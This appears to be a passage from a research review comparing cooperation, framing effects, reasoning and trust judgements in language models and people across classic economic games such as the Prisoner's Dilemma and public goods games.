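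The last two columns show why the final round is informative. As in a single-round game, a player who cares only about points should defect in round 10. If both players will defect in round 10 whatever happens, cooperating in round 9 can't earn any reward, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People rarely follow it all the way. Affonso cites final-round cooperation of 10% to 20% in human experiments.

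Affonso describes three endgame patterns. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in more than half of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about as often as Opus 4.6 in round 9 but never in round 10, so it took only the first step of backward induction. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. An experimenter who stopped the game after nine rounds would have had little reason to suspect that Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were following different rules.

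Some of Affonso's labels are stronger than the evidence for them. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperated straight after a defection, and likens this to grim trigger, the strategy of answering one defection by defecting for good. But tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, also never cooperates straight after a defection. The strategies differ only once the partner has gone back to cooperating, when only tit-for-tat cooperates again, so a low cooperation rate straight after a defection is consistent with both.

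No single account of how AI models treat cooperation fits these results, and cooperation rates don't follow a simple trend over time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, up from 23.0% for GPT-5.3. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, then fell to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while its two small ones were near 40%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and these results give no reason to think that their behaviour can be predicted from that of their predecessors.

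### Known and uncertain endings

Affonso's models always knew when the game would end. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared known endings with uncertain ones, using a human experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó published in 2005. Players earned 65 points each for mutual cooperation and 35 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 100 and the partner got 10. In some matches, players knew there would be 1, 2 or 4 rounds. In others, a die roll after each round decided whether the match went on. The chance of continuing was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, so the expected lengths were also 1, 2 and 4 rounds.

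An uncertain ending can make cooperation worthwhile because the players never know which round is the last. Suppose the chance of another round is *δ* and each player defects for good once the other has defected. Always cooperating then earns 65 / (1 − *δ*) on average, and defecting at once earns 100 + 35*δ* / (1 − *δ*). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting if *δ* is at least 35/65, or about 0.54. When *δ* is 0.5, defecting earns 135 and cooperating earns 130. When *δ* is 0.75, defecting earns 205 and cooperating earns 260.

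Six models from 2024 and early 2025 played the same matches against each other, prompted to act as undergraduates in the original study. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Expected rounds | People, uncertain end | People, known end | Models, uncertain end | Models, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 27.4 | 10.1 | 38.4 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 37.6 | 21.4 | 37.8 | 24.0 |

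People cooperated four times as often when the chance of another round rose from 0 to 0.75, while the models' rate barely changed. People and models cooperated at almost the same rate in games with an uncertain ending and four expected rounds, but the other rows show that this was a coincidence.

The top row is even more informative, because a match with no chance of a second round is the same game as a match of exactly one round. People treated the two descriptions alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions described the match in terms of chance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future prompted this cooperation, even though a second round was impossible.

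That conclusion fits only some of the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of one-round games described as having a known end and in 100% of those described the other way, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 25.0% to 62.5%. The other four models averaged about 9% under both descriptions, much like people. But they didn't respond to the prospect of more rounds as people did, since their average rose to 20% at two expected rounds and fell to 14% at four.

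Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found that five small open models were similarly insensitive, compared with people, to whether they were told they would keep the same partner. People who played 100 rounds cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. No model's cooperation rate dropped by more than about 5 points, and two models cooperated more when told that partners would change. This evidence is weak because the study seems to have run each model only once per condition and reported no statistical tests.

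### Reading a strategy out of the moves

The studies so far test for rules that researchers already had in mind, such as reciprocity. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) instead used a computer search to find rules that predict each player's next move. In its data, 411 people had each played up to 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 scripted bots. Some bots followed a fixed pattern, and others looked for patterns in their opponent's play. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B played 20 games against every bot.

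The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short computer programs. It began with a program that gave all three moves the same probability. At each step, the system gave the language model some earlier programs with their scores, and the model proposed changes to one of them. The system then tuned the new program's numerical settings to the data and scored it on how simple its code was and how much probability it gave to players' actual moves in games it had not been tuned on. Wang and colleagues ran one search for people and one for each model. From each search, they picked the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one.

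All the chosen programs had two parts. One learned which moves had paid off, and the other kept a record of the opponent's moves in order to predict the next one. The main difference was in the size of that record:

| Player | What the program tracks about the opponent |
|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | What the opponent plays after each of its own moves |
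| GPT-5.1 | What the opponent plays after each pair of its own moves |

A bot that usually cycles from rock to paper to scissors plays each move a third of the time. Counting its moves therefore doesn't help predict the next one, but recording which move follows which soon reveals the cycle. The program for people can still learn to beat this bot because it tracks payoffs separately for each combination of last moves. However, it learns only from the move it played, while the programs for the language models also calculate what the other moves would have earned, so they can learn more from each round.

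The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and found the bots' patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates against many of the fixed-pattern bots. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on. When Wang and colleagues refitted each program to the other players' data, the programs for the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 were nearly interchangeable. Programs transferred less well between people and models, in either direction, than the programs originally found for each player predicted that player.

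The instructions may account for some of the difference. The models received a written list of every earlier round and a request to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw each round's result as it happened and had to remember earlier ones, so a smaller record could reflect limited memory rather than a simpler view of the opponent. The program for people also describes 411 individuals, most of whom played a single game, and it may hide a minority who tracked their opponent more closely. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide, not as descriptions of what happens inside them.

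Results of this kind also go out of date quickly. Zheng and colleagues had their six older models play rock-paper-scissors against two bots. Against one bot, people won about 6 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost about 6 more than they won.

The bigger limit for studying cooperation is the choice of game. A player of rock-paper-scissors wins only when the opponent loses, so we can't learn from the programs about trust, generosity or forgiveness. (A win added 3 points and a loss subtracted 1, so two players who took turns winning would both do better than by playing at random, but a scripted bot can't agree to that.) A program that predicts an opponent well could help a player either cooperate with that opponent or exploit them. None of these studies has yet run the same search on a Prisoner's Dilemma, which might show whether people and models track a partner's past behaviour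 differently.

### "Nicer than humans"

*Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) examines how language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Gao and Raffo's summary, it found that some frontier models cooperated more often than people. That result applied to the models of the time and no longer describes language models in general.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that newer models mostly defect in single-round games and so cooperate less than people, though signals that the partner is similar can reverse this. The change was already visible in Zheng and colleagues' data, where o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before answering, never cooperated when they knew the game had only one round.

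In repeated games, whether a language model cooperates more than people do depends on the model, the length of the game and how the partner behaves. Claude Opus 4.6 opened with cooperation in all its games, while GPT-5 Nano was less cooperative than any human group that Affonso cites.

### What choices cannot settle

Affonso interprets final-round cooperation by the Claude models as a sign that they value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may simply not apply backward induction to these games. An even simpler possibility is that a model copies its partner's last move. A player that did this would cooperate after nearly every cooperation and almost no defections, including in round 10, and Opus 4.6's figures look much like that. Such a player would not need to care about its partner or understand the payoffs, because it would only have to find one letter in the prompt.

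The models' written explanations aren't enough to show how they represent a game. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words in its explanations, compared with 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano, and that the Gemini 3 models switched from words about trust to words about defection in round 10. The words change along with the choices, but they could be a by-product of the process that produces the choices. Wang and colleagues warn that such explanations don't always reflect what a model does, and suggest looking inside the models for the records of the opponent that the team's programs contain.

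Human choices are ambiguous in the same way. People on the lattice who cooperated in consecutive rounds may have been loyal to their neighbours, slow to change their minds or hoping to set an example, and their recorded choices would look the same in each case. Researchers can ask people how much conflict they saw in the game, as Gerpott and Columbus did, and can test a model by replaying the same history with different payoffs. If Opus 4.6 only copies its partner's last move, doubling the reward for defecting should not change its next move.

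## What changes a model's choice: words, payoffs and reasoning

A player who copies the partner's last move and a player who weighs the payoffs can make the same choices, but they react differently when an experimenter changes the game. Renaming the options should not affect a player who weighs the payoffs, while a player who goes by the wording should choose the same way even if the payoffs change. Testing both changes shows which parts of the description a choice depends on, and it works even on models whose internal numbers only the company can see.

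### One game, five descriptions

The switch from Cooperate and Defect to Circle and Square, described earlier, was the last step of a longer test that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran on four open models from 2024. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself and had to answer with a single word. The first description named the Prisoner's Dilemma and included a remark that its equilibrium is for both players to defect, although both do better by cooperating. The researchers then changed the description in steps. They removed the remark, replaced the name with "Two-Player Decision Task", doubled every payoff and added 1 (0, 1, 3 and 5 became 1, 3, 7 and 11), and finally switched to Circle and Square. The table shows how often the first player cooperated, in per cent.

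| Description | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No remark about the equilibrium | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| No name | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rescaled payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models cooperated at or near 100% until the last step. Cooperating throughout was defensible, because the prompt told each model to maximise its own total payoff, and with the original payoffs two players who always cooperate earn 150 points each, compared with 50 each if they always defect. The same reasoning applies equally with Circle and Square, so models that relied on it should have kept cooperating.

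Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, behaved differently. It almost never cooperated when the description contained the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", but cooperated about half the time when the name was removed, even though the options were still called Cooperate and Defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it defected because it recognised a famous game, not because it had worked through the payoffs. Wording therefore influenced all four models, but they responded to different words, and their choices shifted in opposite directions.

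The size of the label effect also depends on how researchers pick a model's answer from its probabilities. The figures above come from sampling, which sometimes selects the less likely word. When the researchers always took the likelier word, Qwen2.5-32B cooperated in only 8% of rounds with Circle and Square, but Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in all of them, so its drop disappeared. This may not show a preference for cooperation, because Circle, the cooperative option, was also listed first, and a model that always chose the first option would produce the same result.

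The researchers also generated 48 games with random payoffs, all with Circle and Square as options. Six were social dilemmas, with payoffs in the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The three larger models cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds of these six games, and Qwen2.5-72B never cooperated in more than 1%. The random games changed the payoffs as well as the words, so the drop from 100% may not be due to the words alone. In one of them, cooperation raises the players' payoffs only from 5 and 6 to 6 and 7, whereas in the original game it triples them. The Circle and Square version of the original game is therefore a cleaner test of the labels' effect. Llama-3-8B cooperated in 95% of rounds of that random game, despite the small gain, but in at most 2% of rounds of four of the others.

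Without the familiar words, the models usually failed to play close to an equilibrium. Qwen2.5-72B came close in 42% of the 48 games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. No model came close in the twelve games whose only equilibrium requires both players to randomise.

Some newer models cooperate even when no option is labelled "Cooperate". Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time in Affonso's tests, which labelled the options with neutral letters. The labels can't explain this cooperation, though other wording in the prompts might.

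### Names and labels in human experiments

People also respond to a game's name. In experiments published in 2004, Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American college students, and separately Israeli pilots and their instructors, play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They told some players it was the "Community Game" and others it was the "Wall Street Game". According to Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), a law school's summary of the result, people were far less likely to cooperate under the Wall Street name, and most of them ended with fewer points. Observers who tried to predict the players' moves underestimated the effect of the name, and the players' reputations did not help predict who would cooperate.

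Later experiments with similar names suggest that a game's name can change what people do, but not always in the direction the name implies. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". But *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found higher contributions under the Wall Street name in a repeated game in which one player moved first.

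Ellingsen and colleagues also tested why names matter. The word "Community" might make people want to cooperate, or it might make them expect others to cooperate. If it only changes expectations, it should have no effect when players don't have to guess what their partner will do. The effect did vanish when players moved one after the other and when only one of them had a choice to make, which supports the second explanation. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership*, the reversed effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them.

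This fits the earlier example of a player whose guilt turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, so that they cooperate only if their partner probably will. A friendlier name for the game can lead that player to cooperate by making the partner seem more likely to cooperate, without making the player more generous. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023) cites supporting evidence from dictator games, where the recipient has no move to predict and superficial labels made little difference. The paper's own public goods experiment produced mixed results on framing, but players' concern for others and their expectations both helped predict how much they contributed.

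Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, in *Playing a different game*, propose another possible explanation, that a name changes how much people think their interests conflict. Someone who hears "stock exchange" may see the same payoffs as more of a contest. The two explanations are compatible, because a person who sees more conflict has reason to expect less cooperation.

These experiments changed the name of the game, but the largest effect in the language models came from the names of the options. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) provides a closer human comparison. Participants chose either between "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or between "A" and "B", with identical payoffs in real money. Each participant played 20 rounds, each with a new partner whose moves a computer selected at random. After each round, the participant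 could pay to reduce the partner's earnings.

In the first experiment, with 98 people, the labels had no detectable effect on cooperation. In the second, with 93 people, the partners could also punish, and did so when a participant defected against a cooperator. The moral labels increased cooperation slightly in this experiment. In both experiments, people were more likely to punish a defector when defecting was called cheating, so the labels changed how people judged defection even in the first experiment.

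Most of the earlier studies that Mieth and colleagues review found that moral labels increase cooperation, but in one of them people cooperated less when the options were called "cooperation" and "competition" than when they were labeled with letters. The researchers thought the words had helped people understand the payoffs. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* concludes that people may supply their own interpretation of a public goods game when an experimenter describes it neutrally, with effects about as large as those of labels.

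### Is it the same effect?

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's models could have been responding to labels for a human-like reason. If "Cooperate" raises a model's estimate that its partner will cooperate, and the model cooperates with cooperators, the word will increase cooperation without changing the model's goal. In support of this account, the larger models stopped cooperating with a partner that kept defecting, even though the labels were still there. But the same moves would result if the models had a tendency to pick the word "Cooperate" and a long run of defections in the prompt overrode it, without any estimate of what the partner would do.

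The sizes of the effects are also hard to compare. In the model experiment, both players were copies that read the same labels, so any effect on the first round could grow. If the word made both copies slightly more cooperative at the start, each then saw a cooperative partner and had more reason to continue. Mieth and colleagues' participants met each partner once, and the labels did not affect what the partner did. The labels could therefore have had a similar effect on a single decision in both experiments, even though the result was a fall from 100% to around 45% in one and a small effect in the other.

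Ellingsen and colleagues' design would distinguish between the two accounts. An experimenter could tell a model, in a single-round game, that its partner has already cooperated, and then change only the labels. If the labels still affected the model's choice, the model could not be using them only to guess the partner's move. Researchers could also test the accounts by taking measurements inside a model, where the word "Cooperate" leaves a recognisable trace.

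### Changing the payoffs and the language

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied all the payoffs in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. This scaling doesn't change the order of the outcomes or the best reply to any move, so a player who cares only about its total should play all three versions the same way. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played in English and in Vietnamese, with the options labelled A and B.

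The models played the versions differently. GPT-4o defected more when the payoffs were small, and Mistral Large defected more when they were large. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. By contrast, doubling the payoffs and adding 1 made little difference to the three larger models in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's test, but that test used the word "Cooperate", which may have outweighed the payoffs.

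These results are weakened by the study's inconsistent description of its payoffs, which it ranks as rewards in one part and treats as penalties in another. With the unscaled numbers, two players who choose A get 6 each and two who choose B get 2 each, while a player who alone chooses A gets 0 and leaves the partner with 10. A is therefore the selfish choice if the numbers are penalties, but B is if they are rewards. Only the penalty reading agrees with the researchers' statement that A means defecting. The models may sometimes have misinterpreted the payoffs too. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese with the smallest numbers, was trying to maximize its penalties.

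Their public goods game is a better test of whether payoffs matter, because it changed what cooperation costs. Three players could each put 10 points into a pot, which the experimenter multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and shared out equally:

| Multiplier | Contributor gets back | Cost of contributing | Each player's gain if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.67 | 6.33 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 10 |
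| 2.9 | 9.67 | 0.33 | 19 |

With the wording fixed, all three models contributed more as the multiplier rose, in both languages and in most rounds. Their choices therefore followed the payoffs to some extent. But contributing costs the player money at every multiplier, so by the strict logic of the game the models should have kept the money whether contributing cost 0.33 or 6.33.

With the same payoffs, contributions fell faster when the prompt was in Vietnamese than when it was in English. The difference was largest for GPT-4o when the prompt gave it a cooperative personality, while Mistral Large contributed about equally often in both languages. Huynh and colleagues suggest that English wording may evoke norms of fairness more strongly, but the models may also understand Vietnamese less well. Instructing the models to adopt a selfish personality had a larger effect than changing the language,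 and none of the three then contributed more than about 2% of the time. Most conditions had ten runs or fewer, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Reasoning before choosing

When a model reasons in writing before choosing a move, each sentence it writes becomes part of its input. An argument for defecting can therefore influence the choice much as a label in the prompt can.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested how reasoning affects GPT-4o's cooperation in a single-round public goods game. Four players could each contribute 100 points to a pot that doubled. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. With five or six reasoning steps, its contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. The prompt gave no goal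 and called the options A and B. In one trial, though, GPT-4o introduced selfishness itself when it wrote, as the last of its five steps, to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest.

The researchers then compared models that answer directly with related models that reason first. In each pair of percentages, the number before the slash is for the direct answer and the number after it is for the answer given after reasoning.

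| Models | Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperated | Public goods, contributed | Dictator game, share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 | 50 / 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 | 47 / 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 49 / 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 | 41 / 32 |

Every number falls, but by very different amounts. The Claude row is the best controlled of the four because it compares one model with its reasoning switched on and off, and it shows almost no change in the first two games. The other rows compare separate models, which may differ in more than reasoning. Models also don't always cooperate when they answer without explicit reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, answering this way, gave away half its points in the Dictator Game but defected in 97 of 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas.

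Reasoning did not always make the models less like people. In the dictator game, people give away about 28% of the money on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 came closer to that than the models that split the money almost equally.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos varied the instruction for the same four models in the named game. They report how far play was from mutual defection, on a scale from 0 to 2. Halving that number gives the cooperation rate if both copies cooperated equally often, and slightly overstates it otherwise. In per cent:

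| Instruction | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with one word | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Think step by step | 2 | 0 | 22 | 15 |
| You may reason privately | 22 | 47 | 42 | 67 |

Step-by-step thinking nearly eliminated cooperation in the larger models, while models offered private reasoning cooperated much more. Results in the last row varied so much from run to run that the differences between models there mean little. The step-by-step result is also less certain because the prompts included the remark that the equilibrium is for both players to defect. Removing the remark made little difference to one-word answers, but the researchers did not repeat that check with reasoning, which gives a model room to build on the remark.

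Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game that economists had already run with human players. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose one of two groups and then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Only one group let members reward or punish each other. Punishing cost 1 token and took 3 from the target, and rewarding cost 1 and gave the target 1.

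People contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The four models without special training in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7, and the reasoning models between 5.4 (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini at its highest setting). However, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, with 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at the medium one and 12.6 at the high one. If reasoning itself made models selfish, contributions should fall as reasoning increases. The high setting was run only once, so the trend is only suggestive. Players in that run earned 37 tokens per round on average, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished.

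Llama-3.3-70B's contributions of 18.7 tokens almost matched the human average, but the model sustained them mainly through rewards. It punished 0.06 times for every reward it gave, compared with 1.66 times for people, a difference that contributions alone would not have shown. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether models that prefer rewarding to punishing understand deterrence.

### Do people cooperate by intuition?

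Li and Shirado borrowed their title from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, in which people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate. Rand and his co-authors concluded that cooperation may be intuitive and that reflection leads some people to act selfishly. If so, reasoning would have a similar effect on models and people.

Li and Shirado note that researchers debate whether intuition makes people more cooperative, and they cite work on both sides. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis supports the idea, but Capraro and Cococcioni found in the same year that extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion made people more self-regarding. People who already favour cooperating may also decide sooner because they have less to think about, which could explain the original link between speed and cooperation.

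Even if the claim is right about people, a model's direct answer may not be equivalent to human intuition. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models' first answers cooperative, and that methods for improving their reasoning carry over a competitive outlook from games like poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They did not test either idea. The pattern also doesn't hold for all language models, since DeepSeek-V3 defected when answering directly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated after reasoning.

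### Are models recalling the answer?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a different explanation of why models and people part ways. Textbooks contain worked solutions to famous games. A model trained on them can retrieve the solution, while a person has to work it out with limited memory and attention, and falls back on habits and rules of thumb. Teo writes the difference as

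human choice = textbook answer + *δ*

model's choice = textbook answer

where *δ* is the systematic effect of people's limits. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or reject, and rejection leaves both with nothing. The textbook answer is to accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30%. In Teo's account, *δ* covers that gap.

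Teo presents no new data, but existing experiments bear on the account's predictions. One prediction is that models will give the textbook answer in famous games. Llama-3-8B fits this prediction fairly well, since it nearly always defected when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma and defected much less often when the prompt left the name out. But GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 single-round games, where the textbook answer is to defect. Teo's own literature review reports that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, against 37% for people, and that models divide money more evenly than people do. But the equations above predict that models will be more selfish than people in both cases.

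The recall account could still hold in a weaker form if models retrieve the textbook argument only when they have room to write it out. That would explain why GPT-4o and the larger Llama and Qwen models cooperated in direct answers and defected after reasoning, but not why Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating. The account also needs to predict which text a given prompt will bring up, because textbooks recommend defecting in a single round, while much of the writing on repeated games explains the benefits of cooperation. Without that prediction, it can explain any choice after the fact.

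Teo also predicts that rewording a game without changing its meaning will alter models' choices more than people's. Zheng and colleagues' one-round games come close to testing this. Two Claude models chose very differently depending on which of two descriptions of the same game they saw, but the other four models were about as steady as people. The Community Game experiments don't count against the prediction, because players plausibly learn something about each other from the name "Wall Street", which changes the game's meaning.

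Teo expects people's choices in repeated games to depend more on their own earlier choices than models' choices do. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' results fit this: people were much more likely to cooperate if they had just cooperated, while Llama 4 was not. Part of that gap may arise because some people consistently cooperate more than others.

The prediction about unfamiliar games is the most useful for telling whether a model is recalling a solution or calculating one. Without a solution to recall, a model should depart from the textbook answer, and its errors should differ from people's. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's 48 random games support the first part of this prediction, since even the best model they tested came close to an equilibrium in fewer than half of them. Testing the second part would require people to play the same games.

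## Judging other people's cooperation: ratings and moving scenes

A player's choice in a game depends on how they see the situation and on what they want from it. An observer has nothing to win, so their judgement is better evidence of how they see the situation. Researchers have asked people and AI models to judge people described in writing, strangers' choices, moving shapes and short videos.

### Trusting a manager or a babysitter

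Trusting someone means accepting being vulnerable to their actions, and a player who cooperates first takes the same risk. Psychologists usually divide trustworthiness into competence, benevolence (wanting the other person to do well) and integrity (holding to principles that the other person accepts). *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compares how people and language models judge these qualities.

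The researchers wrote five scenarios. In one, an employee rates a senior manager. In the others, someone decides how much to lend a friend who is starting a business, how much to give to a friend's nonprofit, how many days to travel with a trip instructor, or how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. The descriptions made the person being judged high or low on each of three qualities and also varied their age, gender and religion, which gave 144 descriptions per scenario. GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and two Gemini models (in versions that varied between scenarios) responded to every description 12 times, for a total of 43,200 runs. About 1,000 people, 200 per scenario, each responded to one description from a set of 36. After making the decision, models and people filled in the same questionnaire about the person's three qualities.

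Models and people both gave higher ratings to those the text described as more competent, kinder or more principled, but they differed in how strongly the three ratings correlated. The table shows these correlations for two of the scenarios, with the range across the five models.

| Pair of qualities | Manager, people | Manager, models | Babysitter, people | Babysitter, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
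| Competence and benevolence | 0.39 | −0.03 to 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Competence and integrity | 0.54 | 0.00 to 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.47 to 0.80 |
| Benevolence and integrity | 0.72 | 0.13 to 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.53 to 0.68 |

Lerman and Dover varied the three qualities independently, so if a reader judged each one separately, the ratings would be almost uncorrelated. They conclude that people merge the qualities into one impression of a good or bad person, which psychologists call a halo effect, while models keep them separate, as the textbook theory does. The table supports this for the manager, but much less clearly for the babysitter. In the babysitter and trip scenarios, GPT-4o mini's ratings of competence and integrity were slightly more correlated than people's.

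The halo may also be smaller than it appears from the human ratings. Some people give everybody high marks, which raises all three ratings together even if they judge each quality separately. Repeated runs of a single model vary less in this way. If each participant had rated several descriptions, the researchers could have subtracted that person's average and seen how much of the correlation remained.

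The same problem affects the finding that models are more "rigid". The ratings of the three qualities, along with age, gender and religion, explained 84% of the variance in how many hours GPT-5 would leave a child with the babysitter, but only 21% for people's answers. For donations, the figures were 14.5% and 0.4%. Two hundred people differ in income and in what they consider a normal donation, whereas GPT-5 is one system answering repeatedly. Lerman and Dover acknowledge this mismatch.

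Benevolence is the quality closest to cooperation, but the results for it are hard to interpret. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point of benevolence reduced the loan by about $1,900 for GPT-5 and $7,500 for people. Lerman and Dover suggest that people are wary of kindness when a lot of money is at stake. But people's ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.87 in this scenario, so a regression can barely separate their effects. The levels the experimenters assigned would have been better predictors than the ratings.

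Some models' trust also depended on facts irrelevant to trustworthiness. GPT-5 lent about $5,400 more to men than to women, and $23,000 more to a 60-year-old than to a 20-year-old. People showed no statistically significant difference by gender or age, although a sample of 200 could easily be too small to detect one.

### Do models expect people to be rational or kind?

Deciding whether to trust someone involves predicting what they will do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict people's choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles. The paper defines the rational choice as the gamble with the higher average payout. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a 0.94 correlation with the rational choices, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When GPT-4o predicted what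 monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions about people were.

A second task reversed the problem by showing the models which set of objects a person had picked and asking them to infer what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human observers, because people also assume others are rational when interpreting their choices. The models therefore made the same assumptions about people as the observers did, including the mistaken ones. Comparing only the models' judgements with people's would not reveal that the models mispredict how people behave.

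A similar result comes from a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to half the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 25. If everyone else works that out and guesses 25, the best guess is 12.5, and repeating this reasoning leads towards 0. Shah (2025), in *AI models think humans are smarter than they actually are, study finds*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 expected their opponents to take this reasoning further than people actually do. According to TechWorldBD's *AI models overestimate human rationality in strategic games*, the models adjusted their numbers when the prompt described the opponents as undergraduates or as experts, but still overestimated the opponents' reasoning.

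Nobody in these tasks can help anyone else, so the tasks don't measure whether models expect people to be kind. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) comes closer to measuring this, with six dictator games that differ only in the verb for the available action. Among human participants, 5% acted altruistically when the verb was "boost" and 29% when it was "steal". GPT-4 predicted that 55% would decline to steal, nearly twice the real figure. It also failed to predict that "boost" would produce less altruism than most of the other verbs.

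The name "Community Game" seems to work by changing what players expect from each other. The recipient in a dictator game does nothing, so the word "steal" must affect people in some other way, perhaps by making the selfish choice feel worse. GPT-4 predicted an effect of this kind but overestimated its size. A result from one verb and one 2023 model is weak evidence that models in general overestimate people's kindness. *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) has since provided a test of such predictions that researchers could run on newer models.

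One can also predict what someone will do without working out why. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), models predicted the moves of players with motives such as greed or dislike of risk. The best models were nearly as accurate as people, but they did not improve over the rounds. People, unlike the models, could use what they had learned about a player's motives to predict that player's moves in a second game. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment described earlier, by contrast, GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models found their opponents' patterns sooner than people did. Models may pick up a repeated sequence of moves more easily than a motive that leads to different moves in different games.

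In one test built on stories, the best AI models fell further behind people at choosing social behaviour than at recognising it. For *SOCIALEVAL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) commissioned 153 branching stories and sorted them by how the main character's goal affects the character and everyone else. Cooperation, for example, benefits both sides, while competition benefits the character at others' expense. They tested 19 models, which are now old, and 20 graduate students, in Chinese and English. The best models scored 3 to 5 percentage points below the average student at identifying which line of dialogue showed a particular social skill, and 17 to 24 points below at choosing lines that would get the character to the goal.

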